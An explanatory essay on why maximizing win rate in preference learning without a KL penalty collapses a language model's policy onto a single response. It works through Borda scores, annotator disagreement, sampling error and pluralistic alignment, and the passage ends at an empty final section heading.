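# Why maximizing win rate without regularization collapses to a single response

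## Win rate, Borda score and annotators who disagree

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one of them. Researchers call this distribution the model's policy and write it π. Preference learning happens after the model has learned to predict text. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then raises the probability of the kind of response they pick. This method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become a standard step in building chatbots.

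Win rate, a common measure of success, is how often annotators prefer the model's response to one drawn from a fixed source of alternatives. If training maximizes only win rate, the optimal policy puts all its probability on one response, even when 49 out of 100 annotators prefer a different one.

### How annotators' choices become data

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to text. Labelers marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were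 that one summary was better than another, and the researchers kept only labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time and broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons.

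Preference data is still collected in much the same way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, recruited participants on the online platform Prolific and paid them 14 dollars an hour. They saw two responses side by side and chose among five options, from "A much better" to "B much better".

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, reduce all preference datasets to a distribution over prompts, two distributions that supply the competing responses, and the annotators' choice. The researcher picks the three distributions, which matters because people can only express a preference among the responses they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, drew sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. In 60 to 80% of cases, no response in the set leaned towards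 traditional values, or none leaned towards economic and physical security, although a substantial part of the 15,000 people they surveyed in five countries preferred such responses.

### A probability that is a share of people

One can estimate the preference probability p(y≻y′) from many comparisons. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define it as the average over humans of a score that is 1 if the person prefers y to y′ and 0 otherwise. The randomness comes from which person is asked. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines it as the fraction of annotators who believe y is better. A response compared with itself counts as a tie, worth 1/2, a convention that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) also adopt in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

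p(y≻y′) = 0.51 means that 51% of people prefer y to y′. Practitioners have often assumed instead that there is one true ranking, which interchangeable annotators report with occasional errors. Real data contain both disagreement between people and labelling noise.

In an example from the five-country study, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others prefer a secular one about giving healing time. Neither group has made a mistake, and asking them again next week would change little. Such splits are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets and found that annotators took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt.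 Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of the cases they examined.

Ratings can also vary because of noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had scored the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, and had given it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A difference in values can't explain those scores. Ghafouri and colleagues propose detecting such cases by repeating an item later, rewording it, or reversing the order of the responses. When ten participants in the chatbot-memory study judged the same pairs again after three days, they chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% where they had answered "slightly better". The sample is small, but the result suggests that some apparent disagreement between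 annotators comes from individuals judging inconsistently. Noise and preference are not always easy to separate. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

(The vocabulary varies. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also separates errors from disagreement, but its disagreeing annotators agree on which response is better and differ only over how good each one is.)

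Symmetric noise moves p towards 1/2 but doesn't change which side has the majority. For example, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which turns a unanimous preference into 0.95 and a 60/40 split into 0.59. Noise can also be biased, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in a dataset of harm ratings, where less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful. Removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So when annotators are almost evenly split, noise can decide which side has the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering leads to better trained models.

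### Scores against an opponent

Fix one prompt. Let μ be the opponent distribution, the fixed distribution from which the responses to be beaten come. The Borda score of a response y is the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ:

w(y) = Σ μ(y′) p(y≻y′), summed over all y′.

The name honours Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century. The win rate of a policy is the average Borda score of the responses it produces:

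W(π) = Σ π(y) w(y), summed over all y.

A policy identical to μ has a win rate of exactly 1/2. Over many prompts, one averages W across them.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data. They prove that any evaluation meeting two conditions must be a win rate, possibly with an increasing function applied to the preference probabilities first. The first condition is that a response's score against a single rival rises with the probability that it is preferred. The second is that everything counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so a mixture of two policies scores the weighted average of their scores. This second condition rules out any credit for variety itself, so someone who thinks a model should offer different answers to a divided public has reason to reject it.

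A response's Borda score depends on μ, the distribution its opponents are drawn from. Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses, whose preference probabilities are shown in the table below. The last two columns give the resulting Borda scores under two choices of μ.

| Response | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | w, μ uniform | w, μ puts 70% on response 2 and 10% on each other |
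|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.498 | 0.793 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.378 | 0.451 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.688 | 0.725 |

Response 4 is the Condorcet winner because 75% of annotators prefer it to each other response. It is also Borda-optimal, meaning it has the highest win rate against an opponent that chooses responses uniformly at random. If the opponent mostly produces response 2, response 1 has a higher win rate than response 4, because 99% of annotators prefer 1 to 2. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and 75% of them still prefer 4 to 1.

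A majority also prefers response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, so the group's preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that averaging people's preferences can produce a cycle even when each person ranks the responses consistently.

RLHF usually does not compute w directly. It fits a reward model that gives each response a single number, normally under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the difference between two rewards determines the preference probability. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, this gives the same ranking as w. Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted rewards then order responses exactly by Borda score against the distribution that supplied the comparisons.

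### The reference policy and the objective

The second fixed distribution is the reference policy, π_ref, the starting model to which training ties the new policy. To measure how far a policy has moved from it, one uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), summed over all y.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref.

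In practice, μ and π_ref are often nearly the same. Most of the responses that InstructGPT's labelers compared came from models that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human-written demonstrations, and the KL penalty kept the final model close to a model of the same kind. But the two distributions have different roles. The distribution μ affects only the Borda scores, which determine which responses count as good, while π_ref affects only the penalty for moving probability between responses. Azar and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which π_ref is uniform over three responses and μ covers only two of them. The loss they derive for training on comparison data then determines the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses but not the probability of the third, because no annotator saw it.

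The objective combines the two parts:

maximize W(π) − τ · KL(π‖π_ref).

The regularized win-rate objective takes its form from RLHF, in which Ouyang and colleagues, and others before them, maximized a learned reward minus a KL penalty. Azar and colleagues replaced the learned reward with the preference probability, which makes the first term the win rate.

The regularization strength τ is the penalty per nat of divergence from π_ref, so a larger τ keeps the policy nearer to π_ref. Halpern and colleagues write this weight as 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty. When τ = 0, the penalty vanishes and the policy that maximizes this expression always gives a single response. The remaining question is how the optimal policy approaches that point as τ shrinks.

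### Two responses, 51 to 49

The smallest interesting case has two responses. Suppose that A is the secular reply to the grieving user and B the faith-based one, that 51% of annotators prefer A, and that μ is uniform. The figures are invented. Half the time the opponent's response is the same as one's own and the comparison counts as a tie, so

w(A) = ½ · 0.50 + ½ · 0.51 = 0.505

w(B) = ½ · 0.49 + ½ · 0.50 = 0.495.

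The win rate of any policy is therefore 0.505 π(A) + 0.495 π(B). A policy that gives each response half the time scores 0.5. The proportional policy, which gives each response as often as annotators favour it, chooses A 51% of the time and B 49%, and scores 0.5001. If π_ref is uniform too, the proportional policy has a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats from it, while a policy that always gives A has a divergence of 0.693 nats (ln 2).

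Few datasets could detect a gap as small as 0.01 between the scores. Distinguishing a 51% share from an even split by two standard errors takes about 10,000 annotators per pair, but the two datasets with the disagreement counts above have three to five. If four annotators are drawn from this population, at least three will prefer B about 30% of the time. The mathematics assumes that p is known, which makes the method look better than it would in practice.

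How developers process the labels can change the scores far more than sampling error does. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. For A and B, this turns 0.51 into 1, and the Borda scores become 0.75 and 0.25. Azar and colleagues obtain the same scores for two responses when every annotator prefers the same one. The gap between the scores grows fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.5. This does not change the optimal policy at τ = 0, but at a positive τ the size of the gap determines how far the policy moves.

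## Why the unregularized optimum is one response

When τ = 0, the objective is just the win rate. The win rate is an average of the responses' Borda scores, so it can't exceed the highest score, and the best policy puts all its probability on the response with that score. Writing out the short proof shows which assumptions the result needs.

### The proof

Fix a prompt with finitely many possible responses. The policy has no influence on their Borda scores w(y). Call the highest score w*.

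The win rate W(π) is the average of the individual responses' win rates, weighted by their probabilities π(y), so it is linear in π. If a model follows policy π₁ a fraction t of the time and π₂ the rest of the time, its win rate is t·W(π₁) + (1−t)·W(π₂), which never exceeds the larger of W(π₁) and W(π₂).

Now replace every score in the sum by w*. No score goes down, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1, so

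W(π) = Σ π(y) w(y) ≤ Σ π(y) w* = w*.

A policy that always gives a response with score w* reaches this bound, so one response is enough. To find out whether other policies reach it too, subtract:

w* − W(π) = Σ π(y) (w* − w(y)).

Every term on the right is zero or positive, so the sum is zero only if every response the policy can give has the score w*. If only one response has the top score, the optimal policy is unique and gives that response with probability 1.

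By the last formula, putting probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the win rate by that probability times the gap between the response's score and the top score. In the four-response example from Azar and colleagues, with μ uniform, response 4 scores 0.688 and response 1 scores 0.498. A policy that gives response 1 a tenth of the time and response 4 otherwise loses 0.019 in win rate, and nothing else in the objective makes up for the loss.

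If several responses tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, so collapse to a single response is only one of many optima. Choosing one policy then requires a tie-breaking rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, lists the possible outcomes in a fixed order and picks the earliest of those that tie. Exact ties should be rare, since with only two responses they require preferences to be split exactly 50/50.

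Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same argument for expected reward in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They also start from a 51/49 split, and they show in Proposition 3.1 that a policy that maximizes reward without regularization outputs, with probability one, a response with the highest reward. They call the result "almost trivial" and prove it by bounding each reward by the largest one, as the proof above does for Borda scores.

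Rewards and Borda scores are on different scales. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a 51/49 split in A's favor gives A a lead of ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, in reward and 0.01 in Borda score. This difference doesn't affect the unregularized optimum, which depends only on the order of the responses. The two orders agree under ideal conditions. Halpern and colleagues state that Bradley–Terry reward learning without the KL penalty therefore puts all the probability on the Borda-optimal response.

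The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states this result with two small slips. It assigns probability 1 to the response with the highest reward and 0 to every other, which assumes that no two responses tie for the highest reward. Read literally, the formula gives two tied responses probability 1 each, for a total of 2. The survey also calls the theorem "Preference Collapse", a term that Xiao and colleagues introduced for collapse that happens despite a KL penalty.

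### A lead of any size is enough

With two responses, A and B, and a share p of annotators preferring A, the difference between the Borda scores is

w(A) − w(B) = μ(A)(p − ½) + μ(B)(p − ½) = p − ½.

The opponent distribution cancels out. The optimal policy always gives A if p is above one half and always gives B if p is below it. A lead of 51 to 49 and a lead of 99 to 1 produce the same policy. If two annotators in every hundred change their minds and a 51/49 split becomes 49/51, every user who would have received the secular reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" now receives the faith-based one.

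The best achievable win rate changes continuously with p. With μ uniform, it is ½ + |p − ½|/2, which is 0.505 at both 51/49 and 49/51 and 0.5 at 50/50. The optimal policy is therefore most sensitive to small changes in p near ½, where the choice of response affects the win rate least.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) contains a general version of this argument. If several actions tie for best under a reward function, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one of them moves the optimal policy entirely to that action. This jump occurs even if the policy splits ties evenly. With two tied responses, the one given the bonus goes from half of the probability to all of it, and with a hundred it goes from 1% to all of it.

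Adding a penalty doesn't necessarily prevent the collapse. *IncentRL* (2026) gives an example with a single choice between two actions. One earns a reward of 1 but leads to outcomes that fit a stated preference badly, and the other earns nothing but fits perfectly. The penalty for the bad fit is log 4, multiplied by a weight β. The best policy always takes the rewarded action when β is below 1/log 4, about 0.721, and never takes it when β is above that value. At the threshold, both actions and all their mixtures are optimal. This penalty is a KL divergence, but it is a fixed amount for each action, so the objective remains linear in the policy. The KL penalty in RLHF can produce a mixed optimum because it depends on π(y) through a logarithm.

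With more than two responses, a change in μ can also change which response the optimal policy gives. In the example from Azar and colleagues, μ gives response 2 probability m and divides the rest equally among the other three. As m rises past 1/1.72, or about 58%, the optimal policy switches from always giving response 4 to always giving response 1.

### What collapse gains in win rate

The proportional policy gives A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. By the formula for the shortfall, it loses the probability it puts on B times the gap between the scores:

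loss = (1 − p)(p − ½).

At 51/49 the loss is 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. The loss is zero at an even split, where there is no gap, and at unanimity, where the proportional policy never gives B. It is largest at p = ¾, where it equals 0.0625. The table gives the win rates for a uniform μ, but the losses in the last column are the same for every μ.

| Share of annotators who prefer A | Always A | Proportional policy | Loss |
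|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.505 | 0.5001 | 0.0049 |
| 60% | 0.550 | 0.5100 | 0.0400 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 90% | 0.700 | 0.6600 | 0.0400 |
| 100% | 0.750 | 0.7500 | 0 |

When preferences are split 51/49, collapsing to a single response wins about one more comparison in every 200. An evaluator would need about 40,000 comparisons to distinguish a win rate of 0.505 from 0.5001 at the 95% confidence level. For any preference split, the gain is at most one comparison in 16.

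The proportional policy beats an even mixture by (p − ½)², while always giving A beats it by (p − ½)/2. The proportional policy therefore gets only 2% of the available improvement at 51/49 and half of it at 75/25. Someone who cares only about win rate has reason to prefer collapse at every split, but when opinion is close to evenly divided, someone who cares even slightly about variety can have it by giving up very little win rate.

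### Near ties and sampling error

The 10,000 or so annotators needed to tell a 51% share from an even split follow from the standard error of a share near one half, which is 0.5/√n for n independent comparisons. At the usual 95% criterion of 1.96 standard errors, the number is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.01)² ≈ 9,600.

Even with that many comparisons, a true 51% share passes the test only about half the time, and raising the chance to 80% takes about 19,600. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so for a 50% chance of passing, a 55/45 split needs about 384 comparisons and a 60/40 split about 96.

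Maximizing win rate selects whichever response is ahead in the data, even if its lead isn't statistically significant, so what matters is the chance that the less preferred response leads in the sample. If 51% of the population prefer A, the chances are as follows.

| Annotators per pair | Chance that most of the sample prefer B |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% |
| 101 | 42% |
| 1,001 | 26% |
| 10,001 | 2% |

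With five annotators, whether the secular or the faith-based reply wins is close to a coin toss, and the optimal policy then gives the winning reply to everyone who sends the prompt. If the less popular reply happens to win, the policy's win rate is only 0.01 lower.

In practice, developers rarely collect even five labels on the same pair. Halpern and colleagues stress that comparisons cover the possible prompts and responses only sparsely and that the reward model has to generalize from them. The model can reduce sampling error by pooling thousands of labels from similar prompts, but the resulting estimate is an average over those prompts, and a 51/49 split on one of them can easily go the opposite way from the average.

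Sampling error does less harm when it distorts only the size of a lead. Azar and colleagues point out that when 80% of people prefer a response, a handful of labels may well be unanimous. With three annotators this happens 51% of the time. At τ = 0 the exaggeration has no effect, because an 80/20 split and a unanimous preference produce the same policy.

The problem gets worse as the number of responses grows, because the highest estimated score tends to belong to the response whose score is most overestimated. Suppose 100 responses all have a true Borda score of 0.5, and a developer estimates each score from 10,000 comparisons. The standard error is 0.005, and the highest of the 100 estimates is about 0.5125 on average. The optimal policy for the estimated scores always gives that response, although it is no better than the other 99.

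A better algorithm cannot avoid this. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) proves that any learner that chooses which pairs to compare must incur a certain amount of loss. The proof starts from options with identical Borda scores and changes the preferences slightly so that one option becomes the best. No learner can detect the change without making many comparisons.

### What the proof assumes

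Xiao and colleagues explicitly make two of the assumptions, that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses and that training finds the global optimum.

A language model can't put all its probability on one response. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and turns the logits into probabilities with an exponential function, so every token keeps some probability. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite logit. The conclusion still holds as a limit, because the model can get as close as one likes to the collapsed policy.

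If a model can't tell two prompts apart, it has to use the same policy for both. A single response is still optimal, because the win rate is linear in the shared policy, with the Borda scores averaged over the two prompts. A mixture is necessary only when something rules out the policies close to a single response, such as a limit on the distance from π_ref.

The assumption of exact optimization matters more. Suppose a policy has one logit for each of two responses, starts from an even mixture, and follows gradient ascent on the win rate. The number of steps it needs to reach a given concentration is inversely proportional to the gap between the Borda scores. With a step size of 1, response A takes about 5,400 steps to reach a probability of 99% when the gap is 0.01, and about 110 when the gap is 0.5. A training run that stops early can therefore leave a nearly tied pair mixed even though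 it has already concentrated on one response in pairs with a large gap. How far real training runs get has to be measured.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures concentration as the probability that two responses drawn from the same policy are identical. It splits the difference in concentration between a trained model and a human population into two parts. One part comes from limited data, a limited model and imperfect training. The other is the difference between the objective's optimum and the population, which remains however good the data and training become. In the 51/49 case at τ = 0, two draws from the optimal policy always match, while two draws from the proportional policy match 50.02% of the time, a difference due entirely to the objective.

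The proof also holds the opponent fixed. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) likewise relies on the preference term being linear in the policy while the challenger stays the same. If the opponent is the policy itself, the win rate is ½ for every policy and there is nothing to maximize. If the opponent is the policy's previous version, each round still has a single best reply, but that reply can keep changing. Suppose that only responses 1, 2 and 3 from the example by Azar and colleagues are available. The best reply to an opponent that always gives 1 is 3, the best reply to 3 is 2, and the best reply to 2 is 1. Training would therefore cycle through the three responses. Objectives defined by an equilibrium can instead have a mixed optimum.

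Finally, Azar and colleagues assume a finite set of responses. Xiao and colleagues put the number of responses of up to L tokens at roughly the vocabulary size to the power L. OPT-1.3B, one of the models they trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so with a limit of 256 tokens there are about 10 to the power 1,203 possible responses. That number is finite, so a highest score exists, but without a limit on length there might not be one. For example, if each extra sentence of sympathy raised a reply's Borda score by half of the remaining distance to 0.6, adding another sentence would always improve the reply, and no policy would reach 0.6. The same can happen when responses form a continuum.

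A mixture's win rate is the average of its responses' Borda scores. An average can't exceed all the numbers in it, so at least one response in the mixture has a Borda score as high as the mixture's win rate. Always giving that response does at least as well as mixing, even when no best policy exists.

### One string or one stance

In the proof, a response is a string of tokens, so two replies that differ only by a comma are different responses. People who worry about collapse are usually concerned with larger differences, such as the difference between a secular and a faith-based answer. Halpern and colleagues note that the same substantive answer can be paraphrased, reordered, or made longer or shorter.

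Under the theorem, the optimal policy repeats one reply word for word. In practice, different wordings of an answer often score almost the same, so a policy can vary its wording and stay very close to optimal. A policy that spreads its probability over ten wordings, all within 0.002 of the best one, loses less than 0.002 in win rate. A model can therefore phrase its answer differently each time even though the other stance has disappeared completely, and counting distinct strings would not reveal that the stance is missing.

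The winning response also does not have to come from the stance that is more popular on average. Suppose secular replies score higher on average, ranging from 0.495 to 0.510, while faith-based replies range from 0.480 to 0.512. The optimum is still a faith-based reply, because only the highest-scoring wording counts. Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda scores favour compromise responses to which no group strongly objects, so a reply that offers both faith and time as sources of comfort could beat either one-sided reply.

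Near-duplicates affect the scores as well as the counting. If annotators compare responses drawn evenly from a list and one answer appears on it in many versions, μ gives that answer more weight. In the four-response example, adding copies of response 2 has the same effect as raising m. Response 4 is still Borda-optimal with four copies in total, but response 1 becomes optimal with five. The fifth copy changes the response that the optimal policy gives every user, even though it adds no information about anyone's preferences.

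Researchers use different rules to group strings into stances. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study models trained without annotators to solve problems with checkable answers. Because the same output almost never occurs twice, they group outputs into "strategies" that training reinforces or suppresses together. On mathematics problems, these groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so any mixture of correct solutions would be optimal, but they prove that, under their assumptions, common training algorithms still concentrate nearly all the probability on one strategy.

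The optimal policy collapses to a single response for each prompt, but that response can differ between prompts, and a prompt may include the whole conversation so far. If a user mentions her church before describing her loss, that is a different prompt, and its annotators may mostly prefer the faith-based reply. If every prompt showed which of the two replies its sender preferred, and the annotators for each prompt shared that preference, the optimal policy would give everyone the reply they wanted, and its win rate against a uniform μ would be 0.75 instead of 0.505. Without such clues, small differences in wording can determine which reply the policy gives. "I'm struggling with a loss" might split 51/49 and "I'm having a hard time after a loss" 49/51, and the same person would then always get the secular reply to the first and the faith-based reply to the second.

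## Whose preferences disappear, and whether that is a fault

With two responses, the optimal policy always drops the less popular one, so collapse looks like majority rule. Once there is a third, the people whose preferred response is dropped can be a minority, a majority or nearly everyone.

### Three populations

Suppose each annotator has a consistent ranking of three responses, A, B and C, and μ is uniform. The table gives the Borda scores for three invented populations.

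| Population | Rankings, best first | w(A) | w(B) | w(C) | Optimal policy always gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% A, C, B; 49% B, C, A | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.500 | A |
| 2 | 45% A, C, B; 45% B, C, A; 10% C, A, B | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.533 | C |
| 3 | 51% A, B, C; 49% B, C, A | 0.507 | 0.663 | 0.330 | B |

In population 1, 51% prefer A to B and 51% prefer A to C, so w(A) = (0.50 + 0.51 + 0.51)/3 = 0.507. Annotators' rankings give a quicker way to compute w. Against a uniform opponent, an annotator's first choice ties with itself and beats the other two, so it scores (½ + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6. A second choice scores 1/2 and a last choice 1/6. A response's Borda score is the average of these scores over all annotators.

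For populations 1 and 2, let A be the secular reply to the grieving user, B the faith-based reply, and C a reply that mentions both time and faith. In population 1, A wins, and 49% of annotators get their last choice every time they ask. Nobody ranks C last, but it loses to A by 0.007.

In population 2 the two camps are the same size and a further 10% of annotators rank C first. C wins, so 90% of annotators never see their favourite, although none of them gets their last choice either. If a share q ranks C first and the rest divide evenly between the two camps, C scores ½ + q/3 and A scores ½, so C wins for any positive q. Halpern and colleagues mention a classic criticism of the Borda rule that fits this case, which is that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

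For Population 3, let A instead be the secular reply, B the reply that mentions both, and C the purely faith-based one. A is the Condorcet winner, since 51% prefer it to B and 51% prefer it to C. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins every comparison with C while A wins only 51% of them. Under a uniform μ, a third of the opponents are C, which gives B the highest win rate by a wide margin, and the majority's favourite disappears. B stays ahead as long as C makes up more than 2% of μ.

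In population 3, how developers preprocess the labels also determines whether 51% or 49% of people see the reply they like best. If developers replace each split with the majority's choice before training, A scores 0.833 and B 0.5, so the majority gets its favourite back. Halpern and colleagues identify this practice with the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many majority contests they win.

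### Differences between annotators that nobody recorded

The training data contain comparisons pooled from many people, not these rankings, and usually don't record who made which comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the annotators' choices but never reaches the reward model, such as an annotator's identity, the date, the labelling instructions or a momentary lapse of attention. They prove that the fitted rewards still follow the Borda scores when there is hidden context, so training settles disagreements between annotators by a voting rule that nobody chose.

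They illustrate the result with an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else, leaving the grant out has a Borda score 0.3 higher than mentioning it, and the optimal policy never mentions it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the information is worth 10 units to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income student, who finds it annoying. Mentioning the grant then gains 1.2 units per student on average. The comparisons don't capture this gain because they count strong and weak preferences equally.

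More comparisons would not help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number cannot in general reveal which response has the highest average utility. The problem can arise even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. In population 3, suppose the 51% value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the 49% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Average utility ranks A first, B second and C third, and a majority agrees with that order on every pair, but B has the highest Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that a system that gave full weight to intensity would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

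Halpern and colleagues bound how much average utility can be lost by always giving the Borda-optimal response. In their analysis, each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and η measures how reliably annotators pick the response they value more. For large η, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to that of the Borda-optimal response grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No rule that uses a single anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, so some of the loss comes from the comparisons themselves, whatever a policy does with them.

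Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose the majority in population 3 claims to rank B last. Its reported ranking is then A, C, B, which makes the data identical to those of population 1, so A wins. Similarly, the minority in population 1 can get its second choice instead of its last by claiming to rank C first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether hidden context affects a reward model, using a public dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model isn't told which criterion the annotator used. The researchers then measured how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness half, 3.7% after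 the harmlessness half and 25.1% after both.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the model trained on one half of the data or the other, and 53% when it trained on both. In a second version, ranking responses by the bottom of their range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. These results measure the scores of reward models, not the behaviour of trained chatbots, and the researchers knew beforehand that the data mixed two questions. Differences in outlook among annotators would probably be harder to spot than differences in their instructions.

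### The case for calling collapse a fault

People who object to collapse usually rely on three claims, often without separating them: that the annotators who lose out have a legitimate preference, not a mistaken one; that a model serving the public should represent legitimate preferences; and that it should do so by varying its output at random, so that each view appears some of the time. If all three hold, the unregularized optimum is a bad target, however closely training reaches it.

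The usual vocabulary for this debate comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model can take on a given perspective when asked, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value.
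- A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give an answer as a chosen population is.

If each annotator's answer is the reply they favour, distributional pluralism describes the proportional policy, which requires random output. A collapsed policy can meet this standard only if the population is unanimous. A model can satisfy the other two kinds of pluralism without any randomness.

### Mistake, indifference or conviction

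If 10% of annotators mistakenly prefer a reply with an arithmetic error, a model that gives that reply 10% of the time is worse for it. Sorensen and colleagues limit pluralism accordingly, by including only reasonable answers in the Overton window. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it.

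The harder problem is that pairwise shares don't show which kind of disagreement produced them. Suppose everybody ranks the replies A, C, B but cares so little that they pick the one they like better only 51% of the time. The comparisons are the same as in population 1: 51% for A over B, 51% for A over C and 51% for C over B. The Borda scores and the optimal policy are therefore the same too. Always giving A is harmless here because nobody minds much, but in population 1 it permanently gives 49% of people their last choice, so they have a reason to complain.

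Better data could distinguish indifference from disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking a person the same question twice, which would help because indifferent annotators would often change their answers and convinced ones would not. Halpern and colleagues describe related results showing that one comparison per annotator can't separate an indifferent population from one split evenly between strongly opposed camps, but two can, under mild assumptions about how preferences vary. Distributional preference learning can flag a response that people score very differently, but it can't by itself show why the scores differ, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count a person's random errors as hidden context too.

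Many of the splits in existing datasets seem legitimate, since errors played a part in only a minority of the cases that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined. But evidence about those datasets doesn't show whether any particular 51/49 split is legitimate.

### Which disagreements a model should represent

Even when a disagreement is legitimate, a developer could decide that a model should take the majority's side. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge (2026)* states the opposite view as the premise of the field, that the aim should shift from eliminating disagreement to building systems that can represent conflicting values. Sorensen and colleagues give several reasons for representing them. Training on average preferences treats human variation as noise, although it carries information. Many societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake. Exposure to diverse ideas improves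 deliberation, and unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same system.

The last reason bears most directly on collapse. A single counsellor who always gives secular comfort does little harm, because a bereaved person who wants something else can find another counsellor. When one policy answers everyone, that person has no alternative, so the policy's preference for one reply becomes a rule for every user who sends the prompt.

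Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that every model should be pluralistic in every way. They write that distributional pluralism may suit research on culture or creative work but be unwelcome in customer support, where the operator needs tight control over what the model says. They also see less need for pluralism where there is one correct objective, as in a two-player game.

Someone also has to decide whose disagreement counts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgments define success, which could be those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. If the world as a whole looks like population 1 but the faith-based camp has 51% in one country, always giving A follows the majority worldwide but the minority in that country. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population of a general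 chatbot such as ChatGPT would be, but don't answer. They add that for many open-ended questions, it's unclear whether anyone has data on how often people would give each response.

A model should represent disagreement for some questions and some uses. Whether it should depends on which population's preferences it is meant to represent, and no set of comparisons can determine that.

### What a lottery does for annotators

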